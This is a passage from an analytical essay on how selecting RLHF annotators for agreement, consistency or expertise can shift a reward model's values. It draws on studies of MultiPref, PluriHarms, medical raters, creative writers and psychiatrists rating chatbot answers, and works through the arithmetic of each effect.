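At $k = 10$ this is about 5, so the method delivers at most a fifth of the value it could have. RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad when $k$ is large, and it can grow exponentially with $k$ if the tuned model must also stay close to the starting model. These worst cases use populations chosen to cause trouble, so they don't measure how much real users lose, but they show that large losses are possible even with perfect sampling and unlimited data. Chakraborty and colleagues likewise prove in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) that RLHF with a single reward model cannot align a language model with diverse preferences.

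Annotators in a representative pool may not answer honestly either, since Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that they can have an incentive to misreport their preferences. RLHF in effect ranks answers by Borda count, so an answer's score depends on how it does against all the others. If a compromise answer is the main rival to the permissive one, an annotator who wants the permissive answer to win can mark the compromise as worse than the cautious answer, even if they privately prefer the compromise. Paid contractors may have little reason to do this, but people recruited to represent a group with a stake in the outcome would have more.

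Casper et al. do not claim that a better pool of evaluators would solve the aggregation problem, so they list it separately and label it fundamental. The label is slightly odd because they define a fundamental problem as one that requires a method other than RLHF to overcome. In the appendix, they call the reason for the label "Trivial" and say that the limitation belongs to alignment itself, in which case another method would not remove it either.

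The entry combines two problems. The first is that a single score hides disagreement. Elsewhere in the survey, Casper's team discuss reward models that represent several groups or people, which developers could use within RLHF. The second is that a model cannot satisfy groups who want incompatible things, even if it represents their views well. Casper's team compare this to democracy, which also fails to satisfy everyone but tends to be more acceptable than the alternatives. They suggest using social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, to examine whether RLHF combines preferences in an acceptable way.

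### What developers should disclose

Casper and colleagues propose that companies using RLHF for high-stakes or safety-critical applications disclose how they did it. Several of the items concern annotators and the use of their judgements:

- how the company selected and trained annotators, which would help reveal whether they might be malicious, unrepresentative or not up to the task
- how it chose the examples they judged and, if these came from a public product, what it did to prevent poisoning
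- what type of feedback they gave, such as comparisons or ratings
- what it did to check quality and consistency between annotators
- how the reward model handled disagreement, for instance by treating it as noise.

If publishing the details would help others build dangerous capabilities, the company could show them privately to auditors.

A company could meet some of these requirements without revealing much. It could describe its selection process in one sentence about "qualified professionals", and a high consistency figure may only mean that it hired people who think alike. The list omits the annotators' instructions and the labels of rejected candidates. An auditor could use those labels to check whether a screening test had changed which answers the pool preferred.

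Disclosure has since become worse by at least one measure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores AI companies out of 100 on the information they publish, including their instructions to people who produce training data. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Part of the fall may be due to new criteria and the inclusion of companies not previously covered. But scores also fell at companies rated in both years, by 14 points at OpenAI, 6 at Google and 5 at Anthropic.

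## How can selecting for skill also select for values?

OpenAI's screening test may have changed its annotator pool's preferences, but outsiders lack the data to check. Simple arithmetic shows how such a test could shift preferences, and researchers have since found parts of the effect in public datasets.

### What an agreement score measures

Competent people disagree on contested items because they value different things. An annotator who disagrees with the researchers on such an item may have misread the answers, or may have read them carefully and valued something else, but an agreement score counts both as mistakes.

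Suppose a screening test has 20 items, 12 with a clear right answer and 8 that are contested, and the cutoff is 75%, as in InstructGPT's test. One candidate gets all 12 clear items right but agrees with the researchers on only 2 of the contested ones, scores 14 and fails. Another misreads 3 of the clear items but agrees with the researchers on 7 contested ones, scores 16 and passes, even though the first candidate was more careful.

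A cutoff also magnifies small differences. A candidate with a 75% chance of agreeing with the researchers on each of 20 items reaches the cutoff 62% of the time, while one with a 65% chance reaches it only 25% of the time. With 100 items, the figures are about 55% and 2%. A longer test is usually fairer because luck matters less, but if the ten-point gap comes from values, the longer test excludes more of the people with other values.

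How much this matters depends on what annotators are rating. *PhyGround* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI-generated videos follow physical laws, flagged annotators whose scores differed from their peers' by nearly two points on a five-point scale. It interpreted such a gap as "either systematic bias or essentially random scoring", and removed annotators only when several warning signs coincided. That seems reasonable for physics, since whether a ball in a video falls properly is a matter of fact.

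Excluding annotators who disagree with the majority is harder to defend on matters of taste. *Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback* (2026) describes a dataset of judgements on computer-generated images of people wearing clothes. The researchers excluded anyone who disagreed with the majority in more than 60% of cases. Together with checks for inattention, this cut the dataset from about 1.15 million judgements to 480,000. They then dropped the questionnaires on which people agreed least, and average agreement rose from 0.29 to 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing dissenters was bound to raise agreement somewhat, so the rise is weak evidence that the remaining judgements are better.

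Observing more of people's choices would not settle which disagreements are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person's behaviour into what the person wants and a "planner", the process that turns wants into actions, errors included. They prove that any set of wants fits any behaviour if the planner is chosen to match. Someone who always picks the permissive answer about paracetamol and wine may want permissive answers and choose well, or want cautious answers and choose badly every time. Favouring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the two are about equally simple.

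We have to assume something about what people want or how they make mistakes, because we can't infer either from their choices alone. When researchers screen annotators by agreement, they assume that their own answers are right. Few people would object to that on questions of fact, but many would on questions of value.

### From pass rates to a trained model

The effect of a screening test on the pool depends on how often different groups pass it. A group here is any set of people with similar preferences. If group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of the population and a fraction $s_g$ of its members pass, its share of the pool is

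$$q_g = \frac{p_g\, s_g}{\sum_h p_h\, s_h}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all groups, so the shares add up to 1. A group's share of the pool is proportional to its share of the population times its pass rate.

In an example with invented numbers, group A is 35% of the population and prefers answer X to answer Y 80% of the time. Group B is the other 65% and prefers X 30% of the time. If everyone judged the pair, X would win 0.35 × 0.80 + 0.65 × 0.30 = 47.5% of comparisons, so Y would be slightly ahead.

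The researchers resemble group A, and 60% of A but only 20% of B pass their test. Of every 100 applicants, 21 from group A and 13 from group B join the pool. Group A now makes up 62% of the pool, and X wins 61% of comparisons.

The Bradley–Terry model turns these percentages into a gap between the two answers' rewards, and tuning then exaggerates the gap. The last row below assumes that both answers start out equally likely and that the penalty for drifting from the starting model is $\beta = 0.1$.

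| | Whole population | Screened pool |
|---|---|---|
| Group A's share | 35% | 62% |
| Comparisons won by X | 47.5% | 61% |
| Reward for X minus reward for Y | −0.10 | +0.44 |
| How often the tuned model gives X rather than Y | 27% | 99% |

Everyone in this example judged carefully and kept the same views throughout. The developer would see that the pool agrees well with the researchers and that the model almost always gives the answer most of the pool prefers.

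Group A only has to pass about 1.24 times as often as group B for X to win more than half of the comparisons. The test doesn't change how often X wins if both groups pass equally often or like X equally well.

The formula applies to any filter, including filters that don't measure candidates' opinions. The pass rate can be the share of a group that writes fluent English, has a medical degree or can start work on a Sunday evening.

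Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply the same steps to annotators whose judgement shifts under stress. They show that a change in the reward gap multiplies the odds between two answers by exp(change / beta). In the example, the gap changes by 0.54, so the odds of X over Y rise roughly 230-fold. They caution that this result holds for an ideal optimum and that nobody has measured the size of the effect in real systems. A reward model trained on thousands of other pairs also won't fit any one pair exactly.

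### Who gets removed in practice

Putting real numbers into the formula requires answers from the people a filter removed, which researchers seldom keep. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, considered 22 datasets and found only two that still contained answers from known spammers, people who click through a task without doing it properly. In the first, 123 people, 19 of them spammers, rated 350 items for harmful language. The second was a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of them spammers, about their experiences.

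The researchers scored every annotator with three standard methods for detecting unreliable ones, then removed progressively more of the lowest scorers. The methods worked best when very few people were removed. Once removals passed about 5% of annotators, all three methods moved the average label further from the genuine annotators' average. Spammers made up 15% and 19% of the two groups, so a developer who tried to remove them all this way would have gone far past 5%. On the survey, none of the methods ever classified people more accurately than keeping everyone did.

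The methods did badly because they rely on the assumption that spammers answer at random. Most spammers in these datasets were statistically indistinguishable from genuine annotators, and those who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time. When opinions vary widely, someone who always gives the most common answer can agree with other people fairly often. A filter based on agreement may then keep this person and remove someone who thought hard and reached an unusual view.

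These results cover only two datasets and rely on earlier researchers' judgement of who was a spammer, but they show agreement filters removing honest dissenters. Fleisig and colleagues recommend adding evidence that depends less on opinions, such as time spent on a task or answers to questions with a known solution.

### When expertise means reliability

A developer could reply that some annotators really do judge better than others, and that it would be wasteful to ignore this. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, give this view a precise form. They define expertise as a person's ability to judge reliably by their own underlying preferences, and let it vary with the question, so that the same person can be an expert on one comparison and a novice on another. With $b_i$ for the reliability of annotator $i$ (they call it $\beta$, but it has nothing to do with the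 penalty above), the probability of choosing $y_1$ over $y_2$ is

$$P_i(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(b_i(y_1,y_2)\,[\,r(y_1)-r(y_2)\,]\big)$$

An annotator with a very large $b_i$ nearly always picks the answer with the higher reward, while one with $b_i = 0$ is guessing.

They tested the idea on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a figure walk. Four computer programs served as the annotators, each reliable in a different part of the task. The walking figure's final score averaged 259 when each question went to a random program and 890 when it went to the program most reliable for that question. On the pole task, the average rose from 396 to 756, although results varied widely over the five runs.

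Choosing experts can help a great deal when everyone wants the same thing. In the experiment, the researchers also gave the algorithm each program's reliability on each question. They point out that developers can't look this up for real people.

As in ordinary RLHF, the reward $r$ is the same for everyone, even though the definition mentions each person's own preferences. People can differ only in how often they get the shared answer right, so this setup cannot represent a pharmacist and a patient who both know the dose but disagree about the wine.

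In the example, group A chooses X 80% of the time, which requires its reliability times the reward gap to be 1.39. Group B chooses X 30% of the time, which requires a product of −0.85. Reliability is never negative in this model, so no single reward gap can produce both figures, and the model has to treat one of the groups as guessing.

If we give each group its own reliability and fit the model to the whole population's labels on this pair, the best fit treats group B's choices as random guesses, even though B is 65% of the population. Group A's choices are more lopsided, so treating them as random would reduce the model's accuracy more. The fitted reward is then higher for X, which lost most of the comparisons. This happens without any screening test and without researchers who resemble group A.

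Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge that inferring rewards and reliability at the same time is very hard. As one approach, they suggest measuring how much a person's answers vary across similar questions. This compares each annotator with themselves, so it might seem to separate carelessness from unusual values.

### Consistent annotators gave higher harm ratings

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, made such comparisons with two public datasets. One is PRISM, in which people scored chatbots' answers. The other is *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), built to study disagreement about harm. In PluriHarms, 100 people in the United States each rated the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful a helpful answer from an AI system would be. Li's team told them to use their own values and excluded 8 others who had failed attention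 checks. The 100 annotators clearly told extreme cases apart, rating plainly harmful prompts 92 on average and plainly harmless ones 7.

Ghafouri's team measured inconsistency in two ways. First, they found pairs of very similar prompts and counted an annotator as inconsistent if their two scores differed by 15 points or more. In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 pairs of ratings (36%) differed by that much. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for nearly the same thing.

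The second measure, the inconsistency ratio, is the one behind their main results on harm. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each annotator $a$ and each theme $t$ with at least five rated prompts, they calculated

$$I_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within theme } t}{\text{average variance of equally large random sets of } a\text{'s ratings}}$$

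A ratio well below 1 means that the annotator gives similar ratings to prompts on the same theme. A ratio around 1 means that the theme makes no difference to how much the ratings vary. Most annotators averaged below 1, and their averages formed a continuous range rather than splitting into a good group and a bad one.

Annotators with a ratio below the median rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than those above it. Across annotators, the correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65. The inconsistent annotators were more permissive, which noise alone should not have caused, because random errors would roughly cancel out. A developer who hired for consistency on this measure would get stricter annotators, and probably a model that refuses more.

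The team then simulated a typical small annotation job by repeatedly drawing five annotators and taking the majority view on whether a prompt scored above 50. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority label on 18.6% of prompts, but their appendix gives a smaller effect for that filter alone. Compared with drawing from everyone, using only the more consistent half changed 17 of 150 labels, or about 11%. Using only the less consistent half changed 11. The 18.6% seems to come from adding the two, which gives 28 out of 150.

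A high ratio also probably doesn't always mean poor judgement. Li's team chose prompts that range from harmless to clearly harmful. Suppose five prompts about guns run from the legal steps for buying one to smuggling them across a border. A strict annotator scores them 90, 92, 95, 98 and 100, while another gives 5, 25, 50, 80 and 100. If random sets of either person's ratings have a variance of 900, the first annotator's ratio is about 0.02 and the second's is about 1.34. The second looks erratic but has ordered the prompts sensibly and distinguished between them better.

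The invented scores also reproduce the reported pattern, because the strict annotator has the higher average and the lower ratio. An annotator who scores nearly everything on a sensitive theme close to 100 has little room to vary. Part of the −0.65 may therefore come from the scale and from people who judge by topic, rather than from a link between careful judgement and strictness. Either way, a developer who filters on the ratio ends up with a stricter pool.

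### A shift that demographics would miss

Ghafouri's team also tested whether they could predict which annotators would be inconsistent. In a statistical model of 97 PluriHarms annotators, race, gender, age, education, income, politics, religion, social media use and several psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency. The result for PRISM was similar. Small effects remain possible, but the team conclude that membership of particular demographic groups doesn't explain inconsistency, and that developers can't screen for it by background.

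The groups in the screening formula can be strict and lenient annotators who are spread evenly across demographic categories. A consistency filter therefore need not drive out women, conservatives or people without degrees, which is partly reassuring. But a developer who compared the pool's demographics before and after filtering might find no change, even though the average harm rating had risen.

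Selecting for education could push ratings the other way. Li's team found that more educated annotators tended to give lower harm ratings, as did men and liberals. The effect is small, with ten personal traits together explaining only about 2% of the variation in ratings. But a degree and steady judgement both count as signs of a good annotator, and in the same dataset a degree goes with more lenient ratings and steady judgement with stricter ones. Different ways of selecting for skill can therefore favor different political or moral views, so a developer would have to check each filter separately.

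### Answers that were never preferences

Despite these risks, Ghafouri and colleagues argue for some filtering. They draw on sixty years of survey research, beginning with the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes, and people often give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a label from an annotator with no preference represents no one's values, so removing it silences nobody and diversity is not a reason to keep it.

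One annotator in PRISM saw a chatbot reply to "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help, and scored the identical exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. It's hard to think of a value that would explain this. The team examined 44 cases in which someone scored the same answer from the same model at least 15 points apart, and judged 25 of them to be non-attitudes. They attributed another 14 to preferences that people construct on the spot. For example, an annotator scored a chatbot's neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one day and evasive on the other. Four cases looked like confusion or inattention, and one like a real but unsettled opinion.

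They propose that developers drop non-attitudes or give them less weight, and ask better questions when preferences are constructed. When people disagree but each of them is consistent, developers should keep the disagreement and use methods that represent more than one view. This is narrower than removing everyone who departs from the majority, and it directly addresses the confusion that agreement screening creates.

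The evidence for this is weaker than the examples suggest. All 44 cases were chosen because they were inconsistent, so they can't show how common non-attitudes are. The researchers also sorted them partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content. All 18 greetings, thank-yous and similar exchanges were classed as non-attitudes and none of the value-laden cases were, which is roughly what this method would produce. As the researchers acknowledge, it is still an open question whether filtering improves reward models.

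Asking people the same question twice is a cleaner test than comparing ratings within a theme, and Ghafouri's team estimate that repeating 5% of items would add only $250 to a $5,000 annotation job. But it can also select for values, because people with mild preferences answer less consistently than people with strong ones. Someone with a 60% chance of picking the cautious answer each time will give the same answer twice only 52% of the time, compared with about 90% for someone with a 95% chance. A retest filter therefore favours people who feel strongly. A developer might welcome that, since ordinary labels don't record strength of feeling. But if most of the strong feelings are on one side, the filter moves the pool towards that side.

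A retest also can't detect annotators who consistently apply a different standard from the developer's. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" will pass every time, even if the developer meant "informative".

The safest items for catching carelessness are those where no reasonable difference in values could explain the answer. In PRISM, a chatbot sometimes repeated the user's message word for word. One annotator gave such a reply 91 points and later 50, which suggests they weren't reading closely.

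## Do experts and non-experts prefer different answers?

Hiring for credentials shifts a model's values only if people with those credentials prefer different answers. To test whether they do, researchers need experts and lay people to judge the same answers, and they need to know who gave each label. Few public datasets allow this. In PRISM, for example, each conversation has only one annotator.

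### One dataset, two pools

MultiPref is an exception. This public collection holds 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two ordinary crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair on a five-point scale.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that all of MultiPref's annotators came from Prolific, a platform for finding research participants, and that education determined who counted as an expert. *ResponseRank* gives the criterion as a graduate degree in the relevant subject. MultiPref therefore compares people with and without a particular degree on the same platform. The gap between lay people and practising professionals, such as the Supreme Court litigators in recruiting firms' advertisements, could be larger.

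In *Whose Gold?*, published in August 2026, the independent researcher Anik Jha compared the two pools. Two annotators often split, which leaves no majority, so Jha kept only the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. On 23.6% of these, the experts' label differed from the crowdworkers', counting a tie as a label. On 9.2%, the experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners.

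Jha regards the 9.2% as a minimum because annotators are more likely to be unanimous on easy items. Across all 10,461 comparisons, the figure ranges from 2.5% to 29.8% depending on how split votes are settled, a choice unrelated to expertise.

Jha also looked at MT-Bench, a set of test questions with human votes on chatbots' answers, and compared two groups of specialists, the benchmark's own authors and experts they had recruited. On 246 items, the two groups gave different labels 30.5% of the time and picked opposite winners 8.5% of the time. Experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref picked opposite winners about as often, which is a reason to doubt that expertise explains those reversals.

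### How much of the gap is noise?

The two experts on a MultiPref item disagreed 50.1% of the time. With that much disagreement within one pool, two pairs of annotators from the same pool would also disagree with each other fairly often. Jha doesn't report how often, so it is unclear how much of the 23.6% or the 9.2% comes from expertise.

A rough calculation can stand in for the missing figure. Suppose there is only one kind of annotator. On every item, each person independently picks the better-liked answer with probability 2/3, the other answer with probability 1/6 and a tie with probability 1/6. Two such people agree half the time, as MultiPref's experts do:

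$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2+\left(\tfrac{1}{6}\right)^2+\left(\tfrac{1}{6}\right)^2=\tfrac{1}{2}$$

Now take two pairs of these people and keep the items on which each pair is unanimous. That leaves 25% of the items, against 28% in MultiPref. On those items, the pairs name opposite winners with probability

$$\frac{2\,(2/3)^2\,(1/6)^2}{(1/2)^2}\approx 9.9\%$$

and give different labels of any kind 20% of the time. Jha's figures were 9.2% and 23.6%, so annotators who don't differ in expertise at all could produce nearly the whole gap.

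The result depends on how common ties are. *ResponseRank* reports that 26% of MultiPref's annotations are ties. With that tie rate and the agreement rate still at one half, the same calculation gives different labels 26% of the time but opposite winners only 2.7% of the time. Noise would then explain all of the differing labels but less than a third of the opposite winners. Real items also vary in difficulty, which changes the figures again. The 23.6% rate of differing labels is therefore no evidence of a gap between experts and the crowd, but the 9.2% rate of opposite winners may be.

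MultiPref's labels allow a better test. If expertise affects which answers people prefer, an expert and a crowdworker should disagree more often than two experts or two crowdworkers do. Jha reports the disagreement rate only for two experts.

### Why the ranking of models stayed the same

Jha also ranked the six models by win rate, the share of comparisons each one won, first with the experts' labels and then with the crowd's. The two rankings were identical, as they were for the six models in MT-Bench.

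Experts can reverse the crowd's verdict on many individual prompts without changing a model's overall win rate, because reversals in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose two models are compared on 1,000 prompts and the crowd prefers the first model's answer on 520. If experts reverse 92 of the 1,000 verdicts, 46 in each direction, the first model still wins 520. If 56 reversals go against it and 36 go in its favour, it wins 500. That loss of two percentage points changes the ranking only if another model was that close behind.

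In MultiPref, replacing expert annotators with crowd workers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points. The six models' win rates spanned about 20 points, so neighbouring models were 4 points apart on average. Twenty models over the same range would average only 1.1 points apart, so shifts of the same size would reorder some of them. Jha estimates the chance that at least one model changes rank at 28% for six models, 86% for ten and over 99.9% for twenty.

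These probabilities are less certain than they appear. Jha supports the 28% estimate by resampling the real items, which changed the ranking in 28% of cases. But the formula behind the estimate assumes evenly spaced models, and two of the six real models are only 0.8 points apart. Jha gives that pair a 38% chance of swapping, and any swap changes the ranking, so by that estimate the ranking should change at least 38% of the time. The agreement between the formula and the resampling is therefore probably a coincidence, though larger rankings with closer models would still change more easily.

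The win rates are weak evidence of a real difference between experts and crowdworkers. Each model appears in roughly 3,500 comparisons, so if the two pools disagreed only by chance, a model's win rate would typically differ by about 1 point between them. The actual differences had a standard deviation of 1.9 points. However, each annotator labelled about 225 pairs, so a few people with strong preferences could account for the extra variation.

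Disagreements that cancel out in a ranking of models can still affect a reward model, because it learns from individual labels. A reversed label trains it toward the opposite preference for that pair. If the reversals are random, a large dataset averages them out. But if experts consistently disagree with the crowd on one kind of question, such as how technical an answer should be, the reward model can learn the difference even when the ranking of models doesn't change.

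### AI judges agree more with the crowd

Developers increasingly use language models instead of human annotators to judge answers, and they often justify this by how well the model agrees with people. Jha tested three such judges, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma 4, on samples of 2,500 MultiPref comparisons. All three agreed more with the crowd majority than with the expert majority, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points.

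Those figures exclude the 24% to 45% of items on which a judge changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. Jha had planned to use all items for the main analysis. Doing so gives smaller gaps of 2.2 to 4.3 points, and for two of the three judges the gap could be zero.

The cause of the gap is unknown. The most consistent judge had the smallest gap, but it should have had the largest if noise in the labels were the cause, as Jha first thought. The developers may have trained these models mostly on crowdworkers' preferences, but Jha could not check this because nobody has disclosed where the training data came from. The experts may also disagree with one another more than crowdworkers do, which would make the experts' majority harder for any judge to match.

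### What the annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues studied the causes of disagreement in MultiPref, without separating experts from crowd workers. Annotators had conflicting preferences on about 39% of pairs. The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair.

Length contributed to 38% of the conflicts, formatting to 20% and an unclear prompt to another 20%. Factual errors and other outright faults contributed to only 14%. In one typical case, someone asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. The annotators disagree on whether a 356-word answer or a 53-word one is better, and a degree doesn't qualify anyone to decide that.

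Expertise probably matters more for the 10% of conflicts that complexity contributed to. One user had overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat" and asked for an explanation. A physicist may prefer the answer that mentions the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, while the user may prefer one they can follow, even when both answers are correct.

Annotators' values are most visible when they disagree about refusals. In 20% of the MultiPref conflicts, both answers declined or challenged the request, and annotators disagreed about which did so better. The sample from HelpSteer2, another preference dataset, had no conflicts of this kind, so how often values matter depends a lot on the prompts.

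### Doctors and patients

Members of a profession may have a practitioner perspective, meaning that they share priorities that the people they serve don't. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, 2012) cites a survey in which doctors believed that 71% of patients with breast cancer rated keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7% did. Doctors also believed that 96% of patients considering chemotherapy rated living as long as possible as a top priority, whereas 59% did.

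These figures measure what doctors believed about patients, not what doctors wanted for themselves. The gap is therefore a difference in knowledge, and the patients are better informed. This matters for RLHF because annotators often must pick the answer that will help the user most. Even a doctor who shares all of a patient's values can choose wrongly by misjudging what the patient cares about.

But patients' first preferences aren't a reliable guide either. In an American study, nearly 90% of patients with stable heart disease wrongly believed that a procedure to widen their arteries would reduce their risk of a heart attack. Preferences often change once people have the facts. After learning about the risk of sexual problems, 40% fewer men wanted surgery for benign prostate disease. In a British trial, giving women with abnormal menstrual bleeding information and an interview about their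 priorities reduced the share who had surgery from 48% to 38%. Two of the source's three authors had financial ties to organisations that supply such decision aids, though the results come from other researchers' studies.

This suggests that researchers could separate knowledge from values by explaining the facts to lay people and seeing how much of their disagreement with the experts remains. The studies of AI answers below did not do this.

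In those studies, doctors and patients mostly preferred the same systems. In *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases* (Kremer, Knitza and colleagues, 2026), 20 patients and five rheumatologists ranked answers from three chatbots and Google Search to questions that patient organisations had chosen. Patients ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first 59% of the time, and doctors 63%. Google Search came last in 55% of patients' rankings and 57% of doctors', partly because it gave no answer to 10% of the questions, which the researchers counted as last place.

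Within both groups, raters agreed poorly with one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the reliability of a single rater was 0.11 for the doctors and between 0.07 and 0.20 for patients, depending on the disease. As in MultiPref, two groups can rank a few systems the same way even though their members often disagree about particular answers.

Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern at Google in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*. They compared two versions of a chatbot, one designed to prepare people for a doctor's appointment and one with only minimal instructions. Clinicians judged that 67% of conversations with the designed version prepared the patient comprehensively, compared with 51% for the minimal version. Among patients, 74% felt well prepared with the designed version and 57% with the minimal one.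 Yet clinicians' ratings of a conversation did not correlate significantly with the patient's own.

That result doesn't rule out weaker correlations, because the researchers tested only whether correlations were stronger than 0.30. The two groups also answered different questions. Clinicians rated matters such as medical safety, while patients rated their own confidence and satisfaction. A conversation can be safe and still leave a patient unsure what to ask, so the two ratings can differ without either being wrong.

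*Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports another mismatch. Six clinicians rated AI replies highest for quality and empathy on endocrinology questions, while 30 lay people were most satisfied with the replies to cardiology questions. But lay satisfaction averaged 4.09 out of 5 for cardiology and 4.00 for endocrinology, a difference well within the margin of error. The lay people also weren't the patients who had sent the messages.

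None of the three studies is good evidence that doctors and patients want different answers from a chatbot. They also weren't designed to find a difference in values, since they used mostly everyday medical questions and didn't ask people to make choices such as between a cautious answer and a permissive one.

### Trained writers and other readers

The clearest gap between experts and lay people is in fiction. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. The writers and several AI models produced passages of up to 450 words in the style of authors such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The same writers and 516 college-educated readers from Prolific then chose between a human passage and an AI one, without knowing which was which. In one version of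 the experiment, the researchers gave the AI models instructions and sample excerpts. In another, they also trained a model on the complete works of the author being imitated.

| Share of choices that went to the AI passage | Trained writers | Other readers |
|---|---|---|
| AI with instructions only: closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| AI with instructions only: better written | 27% | 57% |
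| AI trained on the author's works: closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |
| AI trained on the author's works: better written | 58% | 70% |

The percentages in the first two rows are converted from the paper's odds ratios, which equal $(p/(1-p))^2$, where $p$ is the share of choices that went to the AI passage. The same formula reproduces the percentages the paper gives for the other two rows.

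A reward model would learn opposite preferences from the two groups' choices in the second row. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the AI passage would score about 1.0 lower than the human one if the model were trained on the writers' labels, and about 0.3 higher if it were trained on the lay readers' labels. The difference between the groups is more than noise, although the lay readers agreed with one another only slightly more than chance.

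The gap shrank from 30 points to 12 after the AI was trained further on the author's books, so its size depends on the text, and the writers had no fixed objection to machine prose. Before that training, the writers tended to reject passages that an AI detector identified as machine-written, while the other readers did not penalise them. Clichés explained about a sixth of the effect among the writers.

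Knowledge explains some of this difference, because people who have read a lot of fiction recognise worn-out phrases. But someone who enjoys such a phrase hasn't made a mistake, so the difference is mainly one of taste. The writers also judged passages by people with similar training, though never their own passages, and may have rewarded the style that this training teaches.

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, reached a similar view by combining five earlier datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length and changes in mood, and trained a separate model to predict each reader's preferences. The readers fell into two groups: one, mostly lay people, paid most attention to readability and rich vocabulary, while the other, mostly experts, gave more weight to how themes and emotions develop. However,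 the experts and lay people came largely from different datasets and had read different stories, so the texts may explain some of the difference.

### Empathy and hate speech

Some judgements involve both knowledge and values. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compares experts' and crowdworkers' ratings of supportive conversations. In 48% of the conversations that experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the reply validated the other person's feelings or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way.

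The researchers suspect that crowdworkers missed nuances or paid too little attention to context. That is plausible for a reply that begins "Yea, we all wish things were different". But the experts were applying shared frameworks for what counts as empathy, which may partly explain why they agreed with each other. The person who received the reply would know better than either group whether it felt dismissive.

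In *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (2016), Waseem compared how feminist and anti-racist activists and crowdworkers labelled tweets that might be racist or sexist. The crowdworkers were more likely to call a tweet hate speech. Activists may know more about context, such as when someone repeats an insult to criticise it. They may also reserve the term "hate speech" for more serious abuse, which is a value judgement. Waseem treated the activists as experts because of their knowledge, but people usually become activists because of their values, so choosing them as annotators selects for both knowledge and values.

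## Do experts agree with one another?

The rheumatologists who ranked chatbots' answers agreed poorly with one another, and pairs of experts in MultiPref gave different labels half the time. Comparing doctors with patients, or trained writers with other readers, overlooks this disagreement because it treats each group as if it had a typical view. Labels alone can't explain why experts disagree, so researchers have to ask them, as Jafari, Rust and colleagues did in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026).

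### Three psychiatrists, 360 answers

Jafari's team wrote 90 messages that someone with a mental health problem might send to a chatbot. The messages covered ten risks, such as encouraging suicidal thoughts, going along with a delusion or supporting continued drinking. They were written at three levels of severity and three of directness. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90.

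Three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through the rating scales together and practising on examples. Each then rated all 360 answers alone on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written them. The researchers interviewed them afterwards.

To measure reliability, the team used the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers:

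$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}+\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}+\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}$ measures how much the answers differ, $\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}$ how much some raters are stricter than others overall, and $\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}$ everything else, including lapses of attention and disputes about particular answers. The result is 1 if raters always give an answer the same score, and close to 0 if the score barely depends on the answer. By a common convention, a value below 0.40 is poor and 0.60 is good.

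| Factor | ICC | A's average | B's average | C's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
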